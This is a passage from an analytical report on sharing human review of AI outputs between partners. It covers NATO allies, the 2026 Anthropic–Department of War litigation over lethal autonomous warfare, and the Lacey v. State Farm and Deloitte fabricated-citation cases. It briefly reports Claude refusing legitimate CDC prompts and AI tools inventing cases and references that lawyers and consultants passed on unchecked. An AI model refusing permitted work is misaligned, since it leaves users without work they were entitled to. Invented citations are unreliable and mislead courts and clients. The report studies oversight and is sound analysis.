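Lin-Greenberg also inferred from uneven public trust in AI that leaders and commanders from some countries might be slower to rely on it. In a 2018 survey, 25% of respondents in the United States trusted AI, compared with 13% in Japan and 17% in South Korea. Within NATO, the share ranged from 21% in Canada to 43% in Turkey. The respondents were members of the public, however, and military officers who have trained with a system may judge it differently.

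Lin-Greenberg expected countries that mastered military AI early to gain influence over their allies' norms and doctrine. If so, differences between allies might disappear because the weaker partner adopts the stronger partner's level of review, even if it would have chosen a different one.

### What allies did in 2025 and 2026

The forecast about data has held up well. In November 2026, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on military transformation, said the alliance had the technology to connect its members' systems but could not share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. He suggested that AI could mask sensitive details so that allies share only what an operation needs. That would make sharing easier but could also hide details that a reviewer in the receiving country wants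 to see.

Older technology causes a similar problem. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that NATO's Link 16 data network carries processed tracks, such as the position of an identified aircraft, but not the raw radar echoes behind them. The sending system discards echoes it cannot identify with confidence. An officer who receives only the track cannot check the echoes to form a separate view. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, the allies pledged to make their AI models and other new systems interoperable, which could ease this problem if the common standards cover raw data.

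Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, warned in May 2026 that each of the alliance's 32 members was responsible for its own AI policies. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), he describes a hypothetical commander who receives contradictory reports from two countries' AI models and has no agreed basis for choosing between them. NATO has common principles for responsible AI, but *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* (c. 2024), from the US think tank CSIS, noted that the alliance had no way to enforce AI standards on its members.

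The German Marshall Fund (2026) said that the United States, Israel and Ukraine were using AI across their military operations, including for targeting, while America's European allies were generally more restrained. It warned that interoperable systems would be hard to field without at least a baseline standard for specific uses.

Allies who agree on a level of review may have to reopen the question when one of them changes its policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that UK defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and yearly reviews of it after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

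NATO's plans for decision time point in the direction Lin-Greenberg expected. More than 30 countries took part in experiments in Latvia in October 2026, which included work on AI for targeting. According to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*, NATO wants to cut the delay between information and decision by more than half and keep human authority over the decision to engage. These aims are compatible if the AI saves time by sorting sensor data before a person sees it, but they conflict if officers or governments get less time to consider the result.

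The forecast about influence also has some support. The Cove argues that Australia has not yet published a standard for how its commanders should handle AI-generated targets. Australian commanders who deploy with partners follow whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. In an invented scene, a commander has ninety seconds to approve a target from a partner's model and asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The commander remains answerable under Australian law, whoever designed the tool.

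Britain may face the same difficulty. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes Britain's reliance on American technology and the partnership on AI and autonomy it announced with the United States in September 2026, partly to make their forces more interoperable. The Lieber Institute asks whether European countries can enforce their preferred standards of human control in programmes that depend heavily on US technology. Like the insurer's staff, these countries' officers can check only the evidence that the supplier's system displays.

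The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* takes the more hopeful view that AI could help coalitions cope with their different procedures, standards and national restrictions. Software might translate data formats, or warn a commander that an ally's rules forbid a certain use. This could make differences in approval rules easier to manage without removing them.

Lin-Greenberg's forecast about trust is the least tested. Lynch's contradictory reports were hypothetical, the Australian scene was an illustration, and the Latvian trials were experiments. The forecast would have much stronger support from a documented operation in which allies acted too late, or struck the wrong target, because they trusted AI to different degrees.

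### Reviews that do more than catch errors

The cost rule counts only the errors that a reviewer catches. People also want human review because they want to be heard, because they agreed to a decision by a person, or because someone has to answer for the result. Suppose the claims AI improved until only 0.1% of its proposals were wrong. A review would then save the insurer 80 cents and, by that rule, the insurer should drop it. A claimant the system refused would have as much reason to want a hearing as before, and the GDPR's right to human intervention, where it applies, does not depend on the error rate.

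Part of this objection is about whose losses count. If a claimant cannot repair a house after a wrong refusal, neither company's figures include that loss. The insurer may even save money if the claimant does not complain, so an insurer that followed the rule would check payments more carefully than refusals. Adding the claimant's loss to the calculation would correct this, but neither company has a reason to add it without a law, a contract or the fear of complaints.

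Other reasons for review cannot be expressed as a loss figure. According to War on the Rocks, UK targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether they should. The article gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also taking part in secret ceasefire talks, which a strike would almost certainly end. If an AI system has identified the commander correctly, a reviewer has no error to catch, but someone still has to weigh the strike against the talks and accept responsibility for the choice.

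The cost rule is still useful within this limit. A partner can commit to the reviews it owes people regardless of the error rate, and use the rule to decide how much further checking is worthwhile. The two kinds of review may differ, because a claimant who wants to be heard needs someone with the time to listen and the authority to reverse a refusal. A clerk who approves 10,000 proposals in advance does not provide that, even if the clerk catches many errors.

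### What better information could change

Shared evidence can settle a disagreement between partners who lose similar amounts from an error but have different beliefs about how often errors occur. Suppose two insurers use the same system and each loses 1,000 euros on a wrong decision. One believes that 0.5% of proposals are wrong and skips review, while the other believes 2% are wrong and reviews everything. A careful audit of 1,000 proposals would find about 5 errors if the first insurer is right and about 20 if the second is, a large enough difference to show which estimate is closer.

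The same audit could make the handler and the insurer disagree. If both believed the error rate was 0.5%, neither would review, because a review would save the insurer only 4 euros. If the audit then showed that the rate was 2%, the insurer would want review but the handler still would not. At any rate between 0.625% and 6.25%, the two will disagree about whether to review, however good their evidence is. Even if the handler knew exactly what a wrong decision costs the insurer, it would still bear only 100 euros of that cost.

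Better information would also help some partners that are short of time for review. If an AI system's confidence scores reliably predicted its errors, a partner with few reviewers could send them the doubtful outputs first. Lynch wants NATO members to agree on how they document their models, how they label AI-produced intelligence, and how much confidence each use requires. A commander with two contradictory reports could then compare how the models behind them were trained and perhaps see why the reports differ.

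The commander would still have to follow national rules on who may approve a strike. The people who make those rules can change them in response to evidence, but the decision is theirs. The retail bank could relax its own policy after several years of good results, while the defence architect would have to wait for a change in the law.

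## When a supplier requires human control and the operator refuses

A company's policy on human review normally covers only its own staff. A supplier can extend its policy to customers by forbidding certain uses in its terms, and a customer who dislikes the limit can accept it, negotiate or buy elsewhere. In 2026, a limit of this kind led to two lawsuits between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the department use its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, while the department insisted that suppliers allow every lawful use.

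### From the 2025 contract to the designation

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the department's work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat this prohibition as a security risk at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the terms were in force.

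In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. It also kept a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, because it believed AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

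Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary of War Emil Michael exchanged draft terms by email from December 2025 to March 2026. On 9 January 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts.

During these months, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The California court found that the record did not show what the executive was worried about. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

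On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement. On 27 February President Trump posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation in a separate post and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

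The department formalized the designation on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

### What they disagreed about

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit described the disputed use as Claude identifying a military target, determining that the criteria for an attack were met, and launching the strike, all without human involvement. Anthropic told the department that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company did not object to military work in general, and RedState reports that it allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

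Michael's memorandum supporting the designation described a broader demand, saying that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such restriction beyond its usage policy. Michael later explained that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban.

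A ban sets a limit in advance and gives Anthropic no part in any operation, but if the department had to telephone for an exception, that strike could not go ahead until Anthropic's staff agreed. If Michael's account is accurate, the department had a good reason to reject the exception procedure, whatever it thought of the ban.

Anthropic also could not enforce the ban once Claude ran on the department's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic might not learn of a breach. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

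The court order describes the banned use as "lethal autonomous warfare", while MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* refers to "fully autonomous weapons". It is unclear from these usual labels whether there is enough human control when a soldier is on the loop, meaning that the weapon fires by default while the soldier watches and can stop it. A supplier that wants a person in the loop would have to specify that no strike may happen without a person's approval.

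### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. Putting a person in the loop is one way to do this, but the directive does not require it.

The 2023 version of the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. It allows such weapons, although senior officials must generally review them before development and again before use in the field. Some are exempt from this review, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack.

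For example, a ship's commander might switch on a defensive system for two hours in a defined area, where it shoots down eleven incoming drones. The commander's judgment about when and where to activate the system could be "appropriate" under the directive. But nobody approved the individual shots, so a contract requiring human approval of every target would forbid this use.

The department can also revise its own directive, but it needs the supplier's agreement to drop a contract condition. The president ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, so a supplier that relies on it should name a dated version in its contract. A promise to keep to "all lawful uses" protects the supplier even less, because the directive is policy rather than statute, and a use that breaks only department policy may still be lawful.

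### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case for setting a minimum can be put as four premises:

1. Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it knows the model's limits and the ways it fails.
2. Claude is not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human approval.
3. A company that knowingly supplies a product for an unsafe use shares responsibility for the harm.
4. A company may refuse to supply its product for a use that would make it share responsibility for serious harm.

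If these points are right, Anthropic may supply Claude on condition that nobody uses it for autonomous strikes. Amodei made the point about knowledge in an email of 15 January, where he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic expressed its sense of responsibility in terms of values, saying that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

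The best objection is that Anthropic knows the model but not the weapon, and how often a weapon strikes the wrong target also depends on its sensors, where it operates and what other checks are in place. A model that is bad at choosing targets in a city might be good at recognising missiles over open sea, and a general ban rules out both uses. The department tests each new model itself with prompts that imitate real tasks, while Anthropic cannot see how the model performs in operations.

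But the department has cast doubt on its own tests. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes a filing in which Anthropic says Hegseth's remaining concern was that the company might secretly build limits into a future model and that the department's testing might not catch them. Such testing could also miss accidental errors. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon has the data to examine suppliers' systems properly, and says the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons.

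This reply justifies caution for now, but not a permanent ban. If the problem is Claude's present reliability, the ban should end once tests show that Claude is reliable enough, and Anthropic's case would be stronger if its terms named those tests. An objection based on the company's values could be permanent, but it would not depend on what Anthropic knows about the model.

### The department's argument

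The department's case also has four premises:

1. The law gives the president and the officials under the president authority over military force.
2. These officials answer to Congress, the courts and voters for its use, and a supplier does not.
3. Whoever answers for a decision should decide how much human control it needs.
4. Armed forces need dependable tools, and a supplier's limits make it less certain that a tool will work when they need it.

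The department concludes that it should set the minimum itself and that suppliers should accept all lawful uses. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). On dependability, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise objects to the uncertainty of letting a supplier keep control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on.

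In 2025, Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a government public health agency. The agency was using a commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model's built-in limits can unexpectedly block a legitimate user's requests, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a military operation.

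A critic can accept that the department has authority over the armed forces but deny that this entitles it to one company's product on the department's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. The department would keep all its authority and accountability if it switched. A contractual ban also does not make a tool unreliable, because planners know about it in advance. They have more reason to worry about a model that selects the wrong targets.

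The department can reply that changing suppliers is slow. It allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Defence contractors had also built Claude into their own products, so one supplier's limits could affect missions run by people who never negotiated those limits. If every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, a few companies would in effect decide how the armed forces may use AI.

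This is a good reason for the department to settle the terms before it depends on a model and to keep several suppliers, but a weaker reason to compel a company that openly declines. Other companies signed, so Anthropic's ban did not determine what the department could do.

Both arguments support refusing a deal better than they support dictating its terms. Anthropic may withhold Claude from uses it considers unsafe, and the department may turn down a product whose limits it dislikes. If they do work together, the department can add human control beyond what Anthropic requires, but it needs Anthropic's agreement to have less.

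### What other AI companies accepted

Much less is public about the terms of Anthropic's competitors. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The pages cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and some later amendments.

An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. None of the Google or xAI papers released to The Intercept has such a section. This does not show that the two companies accepted less human control, because the released papers include OpenAI's agreement for classified networks but not the equivalent documents from the other companies, which The Intercept was still waiting for.

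OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions. If so, it obtained a limit that sounds close to the one the department refused to accept from Anthropic. The strength of that limit depends on the full clause, which might not cover a system in which OpenAI's model recommends a target and separate software fires. In two of the released documents, the department asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals, but both parties said that these were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision.

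In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use". That phrase does not establish that the others accepted OpenAI's terms, although The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes they did. One contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts.

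### What the courts decided

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The statute in the California case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that the statute covers covert acts, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. Lin also found that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

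Lin's ruling protects a supplier that argues in public for human control, but the customer can still reject that condition. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the order allowed it to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Lin did not decide whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already argued in March that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech.

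In the Washington case, by contrast, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation. It gave more weight to the department's need to obtain AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

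This case concerned a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, regardless of the company's motive. The judges did not doubt that its intentions were "noble".

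The two courts considered Anthropic's control at different stages. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could do so by the time of the appeals ruling. But the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. It reasoned that Anthropic could build its contract terms into a future Claude, and that a defence system might then "fail to engage" as expected.

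They also disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. A supplier that builds such a limit into its model now risks a national security designation as well as the loss of a contract, although the majority did not rule that autonomous strikes by Claude would be safe or that a supplier may never ask for human control. MeriTalk reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat, and that Congress had not intended this.

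On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

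The designation stands for now, and defence contractors must not use Claude in their work for the department. If the full court took Henderson's view, the department could still refuse to buy from a supplier that insists on human control, but it could not use this statute to keep that supplier out of other contractors' defence work on that ground alone.

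## Outputs that each partner assumes the other has checked

Partners can each leave the checking to the other, so that nobody does it. This happened to two American law firms in April 2025. A few months later, an Australian government department published a consultancy report with invented references that neither the department nor the consultancy had caught. Anthropic and the Department of War had the opposite problem, because each wanted to decide how much human control was enough.

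### Lacey v. State Farm

Jackie Lacey sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that it had wrongly refused or delayed cover. The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates jointly represented her. State Farm withheld some internal documents as legally privileged, so the federal court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle such disputes. In April 2025 Wilner asked both sides for an extra brief on whether he should inspect the documents himself.

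Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial when he used three AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google Gemini) to research an outline of the brief. He emailed the outline to two lawyers at K&L Gates on 9 April without mentioning AI, and they did not ask about it.

Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the draft. He verified the cases he had found, but not those in the outline, because he believed Ellis George had already checked them. He had worked at that firm and trusted its standards. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, commented on the general argument and presumed somebody would check the citations before filing. On 13 April Copeland approved the text and said Ellis George would finalise and file it. He assumed the people who drafted the brief had checked the cases.

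K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI research tools until they had trained on them, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. But the restriction covered only its own lawyers' use of these tools, so AI research from the other firm still got into the brief.

Wilner received the brief around noon on 14 April and started looking up the cases. One quotation was missing from the decision cited for it, and the case *Booth v. Allstate* did not seem to exist. He emailed the lawyers about both problems at around four o'clock. Two hours later they filed a corrected version without those two errors, and Vahedy said the references had been "inadvertently included". The corrected version still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath and check every citation.

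About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were invented. Wilner wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included the invented material in a judicial order.

Wilner struck out the briefs and refused Lacey access to the documents she had asked for. The two firms had to pay $26,100 towards his fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. Lacey did not have to pay, but she lost the motion. Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle" and did not punish any individual lawyer, according to ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*.

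### How Wilner divided the blame

Wilner blamed Copeland for leaving research to AI without verifying it, and for sending the result to other lawyers without saying where it came from, which put them "in harm's way". He also found the conduct of the K&L Gates lawyers "deeply troubling". They had not checked what they received, and after his warning the new version removed only the errors he had pointed out. He thought filing this defective version without disclosing the use of AI was perhaps the worst failure.

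K&L Gates argued that it had no reason to doubt a trusted partner and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Wilner still made the firms jointly and severally liable, so either could have to pay the full amount. He did not say what share of the blame each deserved. A receiving partner in this position cannot escape liability by showing that the sender hid its use of AI.

In the ruling, one special master applied American litigation rules, under which lawyers vouch for what they file. A company that receives a faulty AI output from a supplier may have no such duty to a court, so the ruling is only a loose guide to how a judge would treat the company.

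### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at Sydney University, then alerted the media that the report was full of fabricated references. It cited books that did not exist and attributed to a federal judge a passage the judge had never written.

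The department had agreed to let Deloitte use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete and format citations, and later confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. In a letter of 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without saying that AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

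Three days before delivery, a department official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues", according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Nine were about broken links in footnotes and three about page numbers. Staff had therefore looked at the footnotes, but checking for broken links would not reveal an invented book cited without a link. The official may have left other checks to colleagues, but if so, those colleagues did not catch the invented references.

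Deloitte (2025) admitted in its apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but did not specify which steps its staff had left out. The department seems to have relied on Deloitte's checks more than Deloitte relied on the department's. The department had paid for expert advice and expected "the highest level of quality assurance", and there is no sign that Deloitte expected it to verify the references.

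The department's files also contain a check of the references made after publication. It lists each reference as "Accurate" or "Review required", with notes such as "Unable to find", and flags one of the non-existent books in the second footnote. Either organisation could have done the same check in June.

Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. According to the Greens (2025), an Australian political party, Deloitte repaid the last instalment of 97,587 Australian dollars, less than a quarter of the 440,000-dollar contract.

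### What a second reviewer adds

In theory, a second reviewer should catch most of what the first one misses. In the claims example, a careful reviewer with a catch rate of 80% misses 40 of the month's 200 wrong proposals. If a second reviewer independently catches 80% of those, only 8 remain. In general, if both reviewers have a catch rate of *c* and their reviews are independent, the number of wrong proposals that get through is

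200 × (1 − *c*)².

Now suppose each reviewer relies on the other, reads less carefully and catches only half of the errors. Together they miss 200 × 0.5² = 50 errors, more than one careful reviewer would miss. The pair does better only if each reviewer still catches more than about 55% of the errors.

Careful reviewers can also miss the same errors. Suppose the files for 30 of the 200 wrong proposals lack a page of the policy, and nobody can spot those errors without it. Each reviewer catches 160 of the other 170, which is still 80% of the total. Together they miss all 30 and about one of the other 170, so about 31 errors get through instead of 8.

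### Experiments on shared checking

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Dietlind Cymek tested for it in two experiments. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some did the checking alone and others shared it with a partner. People who shared it and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even together the two partners did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each checked about as well as someone working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

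In the claims example, a 25% loss would lower each reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 60%. If their reviews were otherwise independent, 32 wrong proposals would get past both, fewer than the 40 that one careful reviewer misses. The drop to 50% in the calculation above is therefore larger than the loss Cymek measured.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) put 36 people, almost all students, in a simulated chemical plant control room, where they could check an automated system's 144 diagnoses against the raw data. People working alone fully checked 112 on average, while those who believed a partner was checking the same diagnoses checked 85. Between them, the two partners in a pair covered an average of 125. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as many as people working alone did and had chosen independently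 which diagnoses to check.

The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but with so few participants this does not prove that the second person was useless. The system also made no mistakes during the experiment, so the researchers could not count how many errors people caught.

Adding partners could make checking less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

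In a chain of handoffs, people usually check one after the other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this kind of checking with a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for 36 hidden letters. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. Neither group showed signs of loafing. Pairs found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for people working alone.

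In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. In the last quarter of the images, Cymek removed the marks to imitate a reliable colleague having a lapse. Pairs still found 67% of the letters in those images, compared with 36% for people working alone.

This is more encouraging for double-checking than the control-room studies. Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference, because the inspectors had only one task. In an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey, people had two other tasks, and those who received a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less. Their pairs still found more defects than people working alone. An insurer's employee with a long queue of claims may be more like the participants who had several tasks than like someone who only inspects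 images.

Errors are also rarer for the second reviewer in a chain. Once the handler's careful reviewer has rejected 160 wrong proposals, the error rate among the remaining proposals falls from 2% to about 0.4%. According to research that Cymek cites, people are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare, so the insurer's reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors than the handler's, even with equal skill and effort.

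Having a machine inspect first may have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people look for defects on circuit boards that a robot had already inspected. According to Robohub, these people found fewer defects in about 90 minutes of work than people working alone. Onnasch expects motivation to fall further in longer, routine shifts with little feedback.

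None of these experiments involved separate organisations. The partners were laboratory participants who represented no employer, had no contract with each other and had little to lose from an error. Loafing could be worse between companies, because an insurer cannot see how carefully the handler's staff read. It could also be milder, because the insurer pays for most of the mistakes. The law firm and Deloitte cases show that checks can fail in this way between organisations, but not how often they do.

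### Disclosing AI use

A note from Copeland at the top of the outline saying "AI research, cases not verified" would probably have helped. Vahedy knew how to check a case and had checked the ones he found himself. He said he had no information suggesting that any of the citations came from AI.

However, disclosing the use of AI does not guarantee that anyone will check the output. Copeland knew where the citations came from and had read the California State Bar's guidance on the risks of AI, but he did not check them either. The Australian department knew that Deloitte was using AI on the code, but this gave it no particular reason to look up the books in the footnotes. A disclosure is more useful if it specifies which parts AI produced and what a person has checked.

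In the claims example, the insurer would learn nothing from a general label, since it knows that AI writes every proposal. It needs to know whether anyone at the handler has read a particular one. But the word "checked" may encourage the next reader to relax. Cymek describes a document-checking experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), *Redundant systems influences on performance*, in which people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had read the document before them. None of the experiments here tested a label about AI, so the effect of such a label on the receiving partner's catch rate is unknown.

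### Naming a responsible reviewer

Ellis George had agreed to finalise and file the brief, so the law firms had, in a sense, named who was responsible. Keech presumed that this included checking the citations, while Copeland thought the drafters had checked them. The firms would have needed to assign the check itself, for example by agreeing that Vahedy would look up every case before the final draft.

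Some evidence suggests that personal responsibility improves checking. Conte and Jacobs found that accountability increased both accuracy and the time people spent on the task. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, the prospect of individual feedback was enough to restore the benefit of a second person. But Cymek kept both people on the task and had each expect individual feedback, which is different from putting one person in charge and letting the other stop.

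In the claims example, one careful reviewer misses 40 errors, two who rely on each other miss 50, and two who both stay careful miss 8. Naming a single reviewer and dropping the other is therefore worthwhile only if the partners cannot keep both attentive, because otherwise it gives up most of the benefit of a second check.

Individual feedback is harder to arrange between companies. The insurer's staff can tell the handler which errors the handler's reviewer missed, but nobody checks the claims after the insurer, so the insurer's own reviewer hears about a mistake only if a claimant or an auditor finds it. Planted errors would be especially useful for giving that reviewer feedback.

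### Hiding the first reviewer's verdict

The evidence for hiding the first verdict is mixed. Second reviewers who had other tasks put in less effort when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not when the verdicts were hidden. In the letter search, pairs found about the same share of targets either way. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of breast screening in which hiding the first radiologist's result led to slightly more detected cancers but also slightly more false alarms.

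*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs whose members checked independently with pairs who checked together. The 198 participants looked for misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation, and the independent pairs were more accurate. This supports having reviewers check separately, although working together involves more than seeing a colleague's verdict.

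In a handoff, the insurer usually knows the handler's verdict because it receives only the proposals that the handler approved. To hide the verdict, the handler would have to send all 10,000 proposals without marking the 160 it wanted to reject. The insurer would have only 160 more proposals to review, and the error rate in its queue would return to 2%. Someone would then have to compare the two verdicts and settle any disagreements before payment.

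Even then, the insurer's staff would know who sent the proposals. Vahedy saw no verdict on the citations in Copeland's outline, but he trusted them because of the firm they came from. And if both reviewers work from a file with the same page missing, hiding the verdict won't help them catch errors that only that page would reveal.

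## Review work and delay passed on to the receiving partner

The lawyers at K&L Gates did not know that nobody had checked the cases in the outline. A receiving partner that does know an output is unchecked must check it, delay using it, or act on something nobody has read. The sending partner avoids a review that it may not consider worthwhile and leaves the work to the receiving partner.

### How a backlog grows

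Suppose the handler reviews nothing and the insurer's staff can spend 1,000 hours a month on review. At six minutes each, they could read all 10,000 proposals that arrive each month. But one proposal in ten arrives without the repair bill, and staff need another 15 minutes to get it. The average proposal therefore takes seven and a half minutes, and the staff get through only 8,000 a month. After three months, 6,000 proposals are waiting, which is about three weeks' work. A claimant who joins the queue then waits about three weeks before anyone opens the file, and after a year the wait is three months.

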